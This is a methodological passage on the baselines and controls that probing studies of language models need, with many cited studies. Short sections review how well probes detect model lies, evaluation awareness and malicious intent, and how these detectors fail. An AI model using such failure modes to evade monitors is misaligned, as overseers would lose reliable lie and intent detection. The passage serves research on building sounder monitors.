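Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found a case in which selectivity ranked probes in the wrong order. They compared linear and nonlinear probes with a method that, instead of using a separate classifier, trains a series of vectors placed before the input so that the frozen model, GPT-2, outputs the label itself. They also ran all three methods on a GPT-2 with random weights. The table gives accuracy in percent for parts of speech.

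| Method | GPT-2, real | GPT-2, control | Selectivity | Random GPT-2, real | Random GPT-2, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| Nonlinear probe | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Linear probe | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

Judged by selectivity, prompting appears to learn the most by itself, but accuracy on the random network suggests otherwise. There, prompting barely beat always giving the most common label (12.58%), while the other two methods scored far higher. Control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe's own capacity, because a method has to recognize a word before it can memorize a label for it. If control accuracy measured only capacity, it would be about the same on both networks, but prompting's fell from 74.48% on the trained network to 7.66% on the random one.

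Selectivity is therefore most reliable for comparing probes of similar design on the same activations. If selectivity differs between layers or models, the only reason may be that word identity is easier to read from one than from the other. This could explain the reversal of ELMo's layers.

### Choosing a probe and reporting its controls

A small study should start with a linear probe, which has fewer settings than a neural network and usually memorizes less. The pipeline above chose the penalty with the highest cross-validation score. A slightly better rule is to choose the strongest penalty whose score is within one standard error of the highest, because Hewitt and Liang could restrict their probes heavily with little loss of accuracy. The control probe should use the same penalty, as in Mehrafarin and Konstas's study, so that it measures how much this particular probe could memorize.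 Choosing the penalty that maximizes selectivity is a bad idea, because it can favour a probe too weak to find the property.

If the linear probe scores poorly, or the researcher has reason to expect a more complicated encoding, a network with one hidden layer of 10 to 50 units is a sensible second probe. It needs its own control task, and its result supports a separate claim, that the property can be decoded nonlinearly. In a convincing example from *Steerable but Not Decodable*, a nonlinear probe with 1,024 hidden units scored at least 0.93 on a word-category task in two Gemma models, while its control scored at most 0.20. A gain of a point or two over the linear probe, with a much higher control score, doesn't justify a separate claim.

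The choice of control depends on the data:

- If words recur in the training and test sets, use random labels per word.
- If the test words are all new, the split already rules out memorizing them. A second split with recurring words is useful only for measuring the probe's capacity.
- If something else could give the label away, such as position, use random labels for each of its values, and also shuffle the real labels within each value.
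- In every case, run shuffled labels as well, and call them that.

The report should give both the real and control accuracies, not just their difference, and specify what was randomly labelled and how many distinct items there were. It should also give the share of test items that appeared in training, the penalty, and the spread over several random labellings (five is a reasonable minimum). Description length is worth adding when two layers or models have nearly equal accuracy, or when the control accuracy is close to the real one.

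For the running example, the main result is still 91% on new nouns. The report would also give the 96% and 74% on new frames, where all 160 noun forms had occurred in training, and the code lengths of 614 and 1,290 bits.

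## Baselines from word statistics and untrained networks

Even if a probe memorizes nothing, it may succeed because the words alone predict the property, or because the architecture passes the information along without any training. To test these explanations, the researcher replaces the trained activations with word statistics or with activations from an untrained network, then reruns the rest of the pipeline unchanged.

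### What the words give away

The cheapest baseline, always giving the most common label, rules out only one explanation, that the labels are unbalanced.

For a bag-of-words baseline, the researcher counts how often each word occurs in each text, ignoring word order, and trains the same linear classifier on the counts. A common variant, TF-IDF, gives more weight to words that appear in few texts, so "cabinet" counts for more than "the". If this baseline matches the probe, the choice of words is enough to predict the property.

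In the running example, a bag of words is too weak a baseline to be informative. The test openings use new nouns in new frames, so they share little more than "the" with the training openings, and the classifier scores about 50%. A better baseline generalizes to new nouns, for example by counting the words that end in *s*. The count is 0 for "The key to the cabinet", 2 for "The keys to the cabinets" and 1 for the other two versions, which the rule can't tell apart. The rule gets half the openings right and guesses on the rest, so its accuracy is 75%. The probe's accuracy, an invented 91%, is less impressive compared with this baseline than with the bag of words.

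The most informative openings have one singular and one plural noun, because the counting rule scores only 50% on them. Suppose the probe gets 98% on the 200 test openings whose nouns match in number and 84% on the 200 whose nouns differ. The 84% is better evidence that the activations distinguish the subject from the other noun.

Text baselines need a limit, though, because a good enough parser would label every opening correctly from the text alone. The baseline should use the words but not the processing that the researcher wants to credit to the model, which here is working out which noun is the subject.

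*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) used a TF-IDF baseline in a probing study of five open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The models read short stories in which something went wrong and judged how responsible or blameworthy a character was. Linear probes predicted five facts about the character: whether the character acted deliberately, acted freely, could have foreseen the outcome, could have prevented it, and had a duty to prevent it. Probe accuracy approached 90% for deliberate action and duty in Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen models, compared with 50% for chance.

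Yu and colleagues report three controls. Probes with shuffled labels stayed near chance, and probes on a random 64-dimensional projection of the activations generally scored lower than the original probes. In most layers, the original probes also beat a TF-IDF classifier trained on the story text, but Yu and colleagues report this only for the three larger models, which have 4 to 8 billion parameters. In the two smallest models, word choice might explain the probes' scores.

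Even for the larger models, the TF-IDF comparison may favor the probe. The models reasoned in writing before they answered, and the probe used the activation from just before the final judgment. If a model had already written that the character acted on purpose, the probe could detect that, while the TF-IDF classifier had only the story as input. Adding the model's written reasoning to the classifier's input would make the comparison fairer.

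Sometimes a text baseline beats the probe. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, recorded activations before a model chose between paths in a simple environment described in text, and tried to decode a path that the model didn't choose. The preregistered probe had a paired accuracy of 0.020 on 293 pairs. A baseline that used only the text and the model's choice reached 0.195. Follow-up work found that knowing the chosen path is sometimes enough to identify the other by elimination. A baseline should therefore include the model's answer whenever the answer narrows down the possible labels.

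### When the label matches the format

Text baselines matter most when each label comes from a different dataset. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) took 250 questions from each of three benchmarks, which tested deductive, inductive and abductive (choosing the best explanation) reasoning respectively. A linear probe on Qwen3-14B, a model somewhat larger than those this report counts as small, identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy at layer 32. But a probe for the source dataset also scored 100%, because the two sets of labels were identical.

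Sahoo and colleagues then used the source dataset, the number of answer options and the response length to predict the activations by regression. They subtracted these predictions from the activations and trained new probes on what remained. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, with chance at 33.3%, and they conclude that format explains the whole separation.

The probe's drop to about chance doesn't show that the model fails to represent the kinds of reasoning. In this data, each kind comes from its own source dataset, so subtracting whatever the source predicts also removes any average difference between the kinds. The probe would have dropped to about chance even if the model did represent them. Because we can't tell from this data whether the probe detected the source or the kind of reasoning, the original 100% accuracy is also weak evidence that the model represents the kinds of reasoning.

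One of Sahoo and colleagues' simpler baselines also looks wrong. They report 33.3% accuracy for predicting which of the three benchmarks a question comes from using only its number of answer options, but this should be 66.7%. Two of the benchmarks have four options and the third has two, so the number of options identifies every question from the third, and guessing between the other two should be right half the time.

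The remedy is to vary the format and the property independently, as the matched openings do with the two nouns. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* tries this for probes that supposedly detect whether a model is being tested. Test questions usually have a recognizable layout, so the study partly separated layout from purpose with a 2×2 set of datasets and rewritten prompts. The probes mostly responded to the standard benchmark layout and did not generalize across free-form prompts.

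Another approach is to remove the most predictive words, as *The Illusion of Intent* did with probes for malicious requests. The AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 in several models. A value so far below 0.5 means that the probe ranked nearly all the malicious requests below the harmless ones, so the activations still separated the classes, but in the opposite direction. The original probe depended on the removed words. To find out whether the activations also carry information about intent, the researcher would have to train a new probe on the filtered text and compare it with a bag-of-words classifier trained on the same text.

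Word statistics can predict a label nearly as well even without texts that name it. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, classified 27 emotions in Reddit comments using only static word embeddings. Removing every comment that contained an emotion word or a synonym lowered the average AUROC only from 0.79–0.82 to 0.78–0.81.

### Places and dates from static word vectors

Static word embeddings are a stronger baseline than a bag of words, because words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors. The researcher downloads a standard set, such as GloVe, Word2Vec or fastText, averages the vectors of the words in each text and trains the usual probe on the averages. The probe can generalize from "keys" to a plural noun that was not in its training data. Averaging still ignores word order, so in the running example this baseline should score no higher than about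 75%, like the counting rule.

Barenholtz used this baseline to re-examine a well-known claim. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2024), Gurnee and Tegmark trained linear probes on Llama 2's activations for the names of places and historical figures. The probes predicted latitude and longitude with an $R^2$ of 0.88 to 0.91 and year of death with an $R^2$ of 0.79 to 0.84. Gurnee and Tegmark describe their findings as "the basic ingredients of a world model" and argue that language models learn more than superficial statistics.

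Barenholtz reran the analysis on the same 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures, with the same split into training and test data. Static vectors reached an $R^2$ of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death, depending on the set of vectors. In a replication with Llama-2-7B, the scores were 0.87 and 0.78, close to the published ones. The model scored much higher, but fixed word associations were enough to reach more than half of its $R^2$ on both measures.

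Part of the gap could come from ambiguous names. "Paris" has one GloVe vector for both the city in France and the one in Texas. Barenholtz therefore added a second baseline, Wikipedia2Vec, which has one static vector for each Wikipedia article. These vectors are learned from the words around links to the article and from the articles it shares links with. The table compares the representations on the places and people that have a Wikipedia2Vec article vector.

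| Representation | $R^2$, latitude / longitude | Median error, km | $R^2$, year of death | Median error, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of words in the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.54 | 175 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of words in the name | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 | 0.65 | 150 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, article vector | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 124 |
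| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

The article vectors closed most of the gap. They matched Pythia-2.8B on coordinates and beat it on year of death, where their difference from Llama-2-7B was too small to be reliable. The comparison favours them in some ways, because each article vector is already matched to the right place or person, which a language model must identify from the name. The place names also came from Wikipedia. The article vectors are most useful for showing that fixed associations can produce scores this high.

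Pythia and the article vectors have nearly the same $R^2$ for coordinates, but Pythia's median error is about half as large. $R^2$ is based on squared errors, so a few places predicted to be on the wrong continent can offset many good predictions. Reporting only $R^2$ would hide one of Pythia's clearest advantages.

Barenholtz then used oracles to examine what kind of knowledge the scores reflect. An oracle given only each place's country, which always predicted that country's average coordinates, reached an $R^2$ of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. An oracle given only the century of death reached an $R^2$ of 1.00 (rounded), because the dataset spans almost 2,800 years. Both oracles scored higher than Llama-2-7B. A probe can therefore get a very high score by sorting names into countries and centuries, without any finer map or timeline.

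All the representations did poorly within countries. In the main comparison, the correlation between predicted and true latitude was 0.35 for Llama-2-7B, 0.20 for Pythia-2.8B and 0.06 for GloVe, and for longitude it was 0.23, 0.12 and 0.05. Within centuries, no correlation for year of death was above 0.12.

Llama's advantage isn't trivial, because placing a town in the right country is a large part of locating it. But the geographic information could come from the probe's training rather than from Llama. The probe is trained on places from nearly every country, so if the activations indicate only that a place is French, the probe can learn from the labels where France is.

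To remove this help, Barenholtz held out each continent in turn. Every representation then did worse than always predicting the average coordinates of the held-out places. The $R^2$ was between −0.94 and −0.22 for the word vectors and the language models, and −0.03 and −0.68 for the article vectors. Barenholtz also predicted year of death, holding out each of five periods in turn. The language models kept a small advantage, with $R^2$ values of 0.11 for Pythia and 0.19 for Llama, while all the static vectors tested were below zero.

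Holding out a continent is a severe test because a probe trained without the Americas, for example, has to predict longitudes much farther west than almost anything in its training data. The failures show that these linear probes didn't find a map that extends to new continents, but the models could still contain one in another form.

The language models still have several advantages in the reanalysis: smaller errors, better ordering within countries and some generalization to new periods. Barenholtz tested no model larger than Llama-2-7B and didn't examine Gurnee and Tegmark's other evidence, such as their findings about individual neurons. But there is good evidence for the narrower conclusion that a high $R^2$ on new places from familiar countries doesn't by itself distinguish a world model from word associations.

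The same baseline weakened two claims about inner states. In 25 open models, probes had separated descriptions of pain from matched controls with an AUROC of 0.91 to 1.00. Static vectors reached 0.85 to 0.88 on the same sentences, while the best simple keyword method reached 0.73. Static vectors did much worse at separating pain from intense positive experiences (0.66 to 0.71), whereas the language models' activations separated the two in every case. For emotions, the original stories weren't available, so Barenholtz used new ones written to similar instructions, which forbade naming the emotion. Static vectors distinguished each of 12 emotions from the rest with an average AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88.

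### Layer 0 as a baseline

Layer 0, the word vectors the model looks up before any processing, is the easiest baseline to obtain because the extraction code usually saves it anyway. It shows how well the probe performs without that processing. Gurnee and Tegmark started at layer 1, so their scores don't show how much the processing added.

In the running example, the layer-0 vector at "cabinet" doesn't depend on the subject, so this baseline scores 50% by design. It shows that the final noun alone doesn't predict the label, but it doesn't test whether the earlier words do. To test those words, the researcher should average the layer-0 vectors of all the tokens in the opening.

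Barenholtz tested layer-0 vectors both from a name's last token and averaged over all its tokens. The last token is often just a fragment of the name, and its vector did about as well as static embeddings on coordinates but worse on year of death. The averaged vectors gave an $R^2$ between 0.52 and 0.60 for both models and both tasks. Most of Llama's advantage over static vectors therefore comes from its later layers, not from a better initial lookup table.

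### What an untrained network passes on

Even with random weights, attention carries a trace of "keys" to the position of "cabinet", where a probe may be able to find it.

There are several ways to build an untrained network for comparison:

- For fully random weights, the researcher creates the model with its usual random starting values. Pythia's step-0 checkpoint is a ready-made example.
- To keep the scale of the trained weights, the researcher replaces each weight matrix with random numbers that have the same mean and variance. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used this method alongside step 0, and its results were closer to those of the trained model.
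- For random blocks over trained embeddings, the researcher keeps the trained lookup table and randomizes only the layers above it.

The running example needs the last version, with random blocks over trained embeddings. In a fully random network, "keys" and "cups" have unrelated vectors, so nothing the probe learns about the 80 training nouns helps with the 20 new ones. The probe would score about 50% even if the architecture passed on every word perfectly. The trained vectors of plural nouns have something in common, so a probe on random blocks over trained embeddings has a real chance of success. Fully random networks are more informative when the same words appear in the training and test texts.

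### The dead salmon and 100 random networks

The argument for comparing interpretability results with random networks is named after a 2009 brain-imaging study. The researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge what the people were feeling. A standard analysis found brain regions whose activity predicted the emotional content of the photographs. The analysis tested many points in the brain without correcting for the number of tests.

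*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* starts by running 300 sentences from film reviews through a BERT model with random weights and looking for correlations between the activations and the sentiment of the sentences. Some correlations were significant before correcting for the number of tests, and a simple probe also scored above chance. The correction removes the correlations, but it doesn't help when a random network really carries information about the label.

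For those cases, the paper proposes a test that runs the whole analysis on many randomized networks and uses their scores to calculate a Monte Carlo p-value. It reports three experiments, each with 100 random networks.

In the first experiment, the researchers predicted the sentiment of 1,000 sentences from film reviews. They averaged BERT's activations over each sentence and trained a linear probe at each layer, then did the same for 100 fully random copies of BERT. Every layer of the trained model beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. At the usual 0.05 cut-off, this means that at each layer, at least five of the 100 random networks did as well as BERT.

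A likely reason is that averaging the activations of a random network produces something like a bag of words, and words such as "awful" predict sentiment quite well. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. Its advantage over the random networks tended to grow in the later layers, and more sentences might have made the difference significant.

The second experiment predicted parts of speech from the activations of individual tokens in 500 sentences. Accuracy peaked in BERT's middle layers, and only those layers were significantly better than the random networks. Their advantage over the random networks was also much smaller than their advantage over always guessing the most common label. *The Dead Salmons* warns against concluding that the other layers lack information about parts of speech. Much of this information is already in the token embeddings and remains after passing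 through random layers. The comparison measures how much the trained model adds, so a layer can contain a great deal of information without being significantly better than the random networks.

The third experiment used Gurnee and Tegmark's places again, with the much smaller Pythia-160M. This time the random networks kept the trained embeddings and had random weights only in the layers above them. A probe at layer 0 predicted the coordinates with an $R^2$ of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 by the last layer of the random networks. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the final layers the difference was clearly significant, at about 25 standard deviations of the random networks' scores.

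The gap of 25 standard deviations mainly reflects how little the random networks differ from one another. When 100 scores are nearly identical, even a small advantage is many standard deviations wide, so the report should also give the difference in $R^2$.

The third experiment also shows why random blocks can't replace layer 0 as a baseline. Random layers lose some of the information in the embeddings, so a trained layer with an $R^2$ of 0.42 would beat the random blocks (0.38) but do worse than the embeddings it started from (0.45). The researcher can credit a trained layer with making the property easier to decode only if it beats both baselines.

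*The Dead Salmons* lists several other baselines. Randomizing only one layer tests what that layer contributes, and a partly trained checkpoint tests what the rest of training added. The paper also suggests rotating the activations at random, which is useful only for methods that examine individual dimensions. It doesn't help with a linear probe with the usual penalty, because a probe trained on the rotated activations learns weights rotated to match and makes the same predictions (or nearly the same, if the pipeline standardizes each dimension).

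### Matching the number of dimensions

A probe on 2,048-dimensional activations has more adjustable weights than a probe on 300-dimensional static vectors, which might explain its higher score. Barenholtz checked this by reducing the activations to their first 300 principal components, the directions along which they vary most. Llama-2-7B's $R^2$ for latitude fell only from 0.88 to 0.86, so the number of dimensions explains little of its advantage.

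A random projection is a check that requires less computation. The researcher multiplies every activation by the same random matrix, which could reduce the running example's 2,048 numbers to 64, and trains a new probe on the results. The new probe has 65 adjustable numbers instead of 2,049. If it does nearly as well as the original, the original score didn't depend on having thousands of weights. A much lower score is harder to interpret because a random projection also discards information, so the lower scores of the projected activations in Yu and colleagues' study are weak evidence about what the models learned.

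### Sparse autoencoders as a test case

Sparse autoencoders show how long a popular method can go without these baselines. A sparse autoencoder approximates each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

$$h \approx b + \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j d_j.$$

Here $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, $z_j$ is its strength, and $b$ is a constant vector. On any given token, most features have a strength of zero. The autoencoder's encoder computes the strengths, and its decoder holds the directions. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to one understandable concept.

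To measure this, researchers often have a language model write a description of each feature from examples of text that activates it. They then use another prompt to test whether the description predicts where the feature is active. Heap and colleagues applied this test to sparse autoencoders trained on Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, including versions with random weights. As a negative control, they gave the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's vector, so the same word had a different vector each time.

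The control scored near chance. But in Pythia-6.9B, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, so by the usual measure, features from the random network were about as easy to describe as features from the trained one. The gap was wider in the smallest models, so the effect depends on size.

However, Heap and colleagues found that the features differed in how widely their activity was spread over different tokens. In random networks, features tended to respond to one token or a few at every depth, while in trained networks they became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. A feature that responds only to "cabinet" is easy to describe, so a high score can just mean that the network has preserved word identity. Heap and colleagues conclude only that the average score doesn't show that sparse autoencoders have found something the model learned, not that the autoencoders fail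 on trained models.

*The Dead Salmons* and a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues both cite *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that sparse autoencoders often generalize poorly. A probing study that uses sparse autoencoder features should also report a plain linear probe on the same activations and the same split, to show whether the features predict the property better. This takes little extra work because the activations are already available.

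In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used trained Gemma and Llama models and randomized part of each autoencoder instead of the language model. The first version froze the feature directions at random values. The second let them move, but only within a fixed distance of their random starting points. The third froze the encoder's weights at random values and trained only the thresholds and the decoder.

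They then predicted concepts such as sentiment or a person's profession from the single best feature. Accuracy was 0.72 for the fully trained autoencoders and 0.69 for the frozen ones, with chance at 0.50. The frozen autoencoders' features were also nearly as easy to describe as the trained ones' (0.87 compared with 0.90). Korznikov and colleagues suggest that this is partly because, among tens of thousands of features, some match by chance.

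The "random" autoencoders were only partly random. The version with movable directions, which produced many of the closest matches, could still learn a good deal because it only had to keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting directions. The two stricter versions reconstructed the activations much less well, explaining about 60% of the variance compared with 85%. In single-feature probing, however, an autoencoder with completely random directions reached an accuracy of 0.70 in one setting, the same as its trained counterpart. Its encoder had still learned when to activate each feature. With a random encoder instead, accuracy was 0.65.

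Korznikov and colleagues also created artificial activations from 3,200 known features. With realistic feature frequencies, three of four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features, mainly the most common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the measures, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders. A method that clearly beat the frozen baselines would have much stronger evidence in its favour.

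### Choosing the baselines

The running example needs three of these baselines: averaged static vectors, averaged layer-0 vectors and random blocks over trained embeddings. Suppose the first two score 74% and 75%, and 20 networks with random blocks score between 64% and 77% (invented figures). The trained model's 91% beats all 20, which gives a p-value of $1/21$, or about 0.048. It is 14 points above the best of these baselines. The probe and the baselines share test openings, so the researcher should resample the nouns to get an interval for each difference instead of comparing separate intervals.

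The costs in the table are rough estimates for the running example, except in the last row, which gives Korznikov and colleagues' training time.

| Baseline | Explanation excluded if the probe clearly does better | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Most common label | Unbalanced labels | None |
| Bag of words or TF-IDF | Choice of words, if the test words also occur in training | Seconds, without a graphics card |
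| Averaged static word vectors | Word associations, without order or context | One download, then seconds |
| Layer 0 at the probed token | Identity of that token | None, if the pipeline saves layer 0 |
| Layer 0 averaged over the text | The model's own word vectors, without order or context | A table lookup, then seconds |
| Fully random weights | Word identity passed on by the architecture | One extraction per network, for at least 20 networks |
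| Random blocks over trained embeddings | Trained word vectors mixed by untrained layers | One extraction per network, for at least 20 networks |
| Random projection to 64 dimensions | The probe's many weights (excluded if the score *survives* the projection) | One matrix multiplication and a new probe |
| Sparse autoencoder with frozen random parts | A large dictionary that matches concepts by chance | About 12 hours on a data-centre graphics card per autoencoder |

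## Whether a result holds on new data, other training runs and other models

The baselines help explain why the example probe scores 91%, but the score comes from 20 test nouns, one sentence pattern and one trained copy of one model. The researcher can use the existing test data to estimate how much the score depends on the choice of nouns, but would need to test other sentences and models to find out whether the result holds for them.

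### Resampling whole groups

A confidence interval estimates how much a score would vary if the researcher kept drawing new test data. The bootstrap imitates this by drawing repeatedly from the data already collected. As in the fixed pipeline, it should draw whole groups, such as all the sentences with the same noun, because errors within a group tend to go together. *Bootstrapping Clustered Data in R using lmeresampler* (2021) describes the procedure, which works like this for sentences built from a list of verbs:

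1. Draw as many verbs as the test set contains, with replacement, so that some verbs come up twice and others not at all.
2. Take all the sentences for each drawn verb, and take them twice if the verb came up twice.
3. Compute the probe's accuracy on these sentences.
4. Repeat 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the accuracies is the interval.

Suppose a probe for tense scores 90% on 2,000 test sentences built from 40 verbs, with 50 sentences per verb (invented figures). If the sentences were independent, the 95% margin would be ±1.3 points. But if errors on sentences with the same verb have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ sentences with $m$ per verb carry about as much information as

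$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent sentences. The table uses $\rho = 0.2$, also an invented figure.

| Test set | Sentences | Verbs | Equivalent independent sentences | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2,000 | 40 | 185 | ±4.3 points |
| Twice as many sentences per verb | 4,000 | 40 | 192 | ±4.2 points |
| Twice as many verbs | 2,000 | 80 | 345 | ±3.2 points |

Forty verbs can't provide more information than $40/0.2 = 200$ independent sentences, however many sentences the researcher writes. Resampling individual sentences in the bootstrap would hide this limit and bring back the margin of ±1.3. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) therefore uses the rule "resample the cluster and never the row".

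The size of the correction for grouping is hard to guess in advance. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) compared standard errors with and without grouping on three sets of questions for language models. Grouping made the standard error 3.05 times as large on one reading test, but only 1.10 times on another. Miller recommends reporting the number of groups next to the number of questions. A probing study should also report both numbers, for example "2,000 sentences, 40 verbs".

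The groups should be about equal in size. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022) warns that otherwise the largest ones may dominate some of the draws. The interval is also slightly too narrow when there are few groups, by roughly a tenth with 20 nouns. Because the probe stays the same in every draw, the interval reflects the choice of test words but not of training words.

### Comparing two layers or two models

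Words that are hard for a probe at one layer are usually hard at another, so a comparison on the same words is more precise than two separate intervals suggest. In each bootstrap draw, the researcher scores both probes on the same verbs and records the difference. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval. Miller gives the standard error of a paired difference as

$$\mathrm{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2 + \mathrm{SE}_B^2 - 2r\,\mathrm{SE}_A\,\mathrm{SE}_B},$$

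where $r$ is the correlation between the two sets of scores, here averaged by verb.

Suppose layer 10 scores 90% and layer 6 scores 87% on the same test examples, each with a standard error of 2.2 points (invented figures). If we treat the two scores as independent, the 95% margin on their difference is ±6.1 points, so the 3-point gap could be noise. If the layers' per-example scores have a correlation of $r = 0.9$, the margin shrinks to ±1.9 points, and the interval for the gap is 1.1 to 4.9 points.

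The same method works for comparing two models, as long as the researcher tests both on the same sentences and uses nouns that are single tokens in both. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library for paired and grouped comparisons of this kind.

### Truth probes and negation

Resampling the test set can't show how a probe would do on a kind of sentence that isn't in it. The best-known failures on new kinds of sentences come from probes for truth. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to predict whether statements such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" were true. Their statements covered six topics, and they trained each probe on five and tested it on the sixth. The probes did well, which suggested that they had found a general representation of truth.

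In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt the experiment on a 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model. On new topics, accuracy ranged from 0.69 to 0.97, depending on the topic and layer. They then negated some of the statements, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy was 0.81 to 0.83 on scientific facts but only 0.37 to 0.41 on negated facts, which is worse than guessing. A probe that ignored the negation completely would have scored about 0.18, so these probes seem to have ignored it much of the time.

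Levinstein and Herrmann then added the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data. Accuracy on the negated facts rose only to 0.53–0.60. They conclude that the probes probably learned some feature that accompanies truth in simple statements. Training on more kinds of negation would probably help, as they acknowledge, but another unfamiliar kind of sentence could cause the same problem.

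### Probes trained without labels

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced a method that needs no labels, contrast-consistent search. It gives the model each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" ($x^+$) and once with "No" ($x^-$). After subtracting the average difference between the two versions, it trains a probe $p$ to minimize

$$\big[p(x^+) - (1-p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\,p(x^-)\}^2.$$

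The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second term keeps the probe from giving both answers a probability of 0.5. The hope was that few features other than truth would satisfy both conditions.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no feature of the question can make both terms of the loss zero. Let $h$ be 1 if the question mentions an animal and 0 otherwise, and set $p(x^+) = h$ and $p(x^-) = 1-h$. The first term becomes $(h-h)^2 = 0$, and the second is also zero because one of the two probabilities is always zero. The loss alone therefore can't distinguish a probe that detects truth from one that detects whether the question mentions an animal.

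Their experiments showed that this happens in practice. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each film review prompt and applied three unsupervised methods to a 70-billion-parameter model. All three fell to 50% accuracy at classifying reviews as positive or negative. Two of them predicted the added word well instead, and contrast-consistent search predicted it perfectly from many of its 50 random starting points.

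In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the methods predicted her opinion rather than the sentiment of the review. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes may have been detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matched the one in the answer, rather than representing anybody's opinion.

A probe trained on labels worked well in all these experiments. A distractor like "Banana" misleads such a probe only if it correlates with the label in the training data, and matched examples prevent that correlation. A follow-up, *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), changes the normalization step so that unsupervised methods are less likely to pick up a prominent distractor. It keeps the same loss function, which any yes-or-no feature can still satisfy.

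### When a probe fails on new data

A model may have a general representation of a property even if a probe for it fails to transfer, as *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* argues. In its main experiments on Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on one of five types of truth, such as logical or fictional truth, generally worked on the other four but did little better than chance (an AUROC of about 0.55) on two kinds of lies. A single probe trained on all the data together did well on everything, so there is a direction that covers all these cases. However, that probe had seen examples of every kind, so its success doesn't show that it would work on a new kind.

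One of the two failures also depends partly on how the dataset defined a lie. The prompt asked the model to play a dishonest person, and the dataset counted true statements as lies because they violated the user's expectations, so a perfect probe for factual truth would fail that test.

The study also looked for a way to predict which probes would transfer. The usual measure of similarity between two probes' weights, the cosine, explained only 56% of the variance in transfer. A modified version explained 98%:

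$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the test activations. This is simply the correlation between the two linear probes' outputs on the test data, so it is no great surprise that it predicts transfer so well. It does give a practical rule. To find out whether two probes have learned the same thing, the researcher should compare their outputs, because weights can differ a lot in directions along which the activations barely vary.

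*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* found a similar pattern in probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. Probes trained on other tasks separated correct from incorrect answers poorly, but new probes trained on each dataset did well. The activations therefore still contained information about whether an answer was correct, but encoded it differently than on the other tasks.

Three scores can distinguish these cases. In the running example, the new data might be openings such as "The keys that the guard lost". Suppose the original probe scores 68% on them, a new probe trained on such openings scores 90%, and a probe trained on both kinds of opening scores 89% on each (invented figures). Subject number can then be decoded in both constructions, and one direction works for both, but the original probe had also learned something specific to the sentences it was trained on.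 Reporting only the 68% would suggest that the model handles the new construction badly.

Probes tolerate some changes in the data much better than others. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tested truth probes on medical questions. The probes largely withstood a change of style, but they failed under negation and when the source changed, even from one collection of exam questions to another. Stable results on familiar data also don't guarantee stable results on new data. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), the standard deviation of AUROC across random splits was below 0.02 for 10 of 11 models, but for two models it rose to about 0.20 when the probes moved to another dataset.

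von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight published probes on 8,916 answers from models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many failed, particularly when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same character. Other researchers should copy that comparison, because a probe can't succeed on it just by detecting which character the model is playing.

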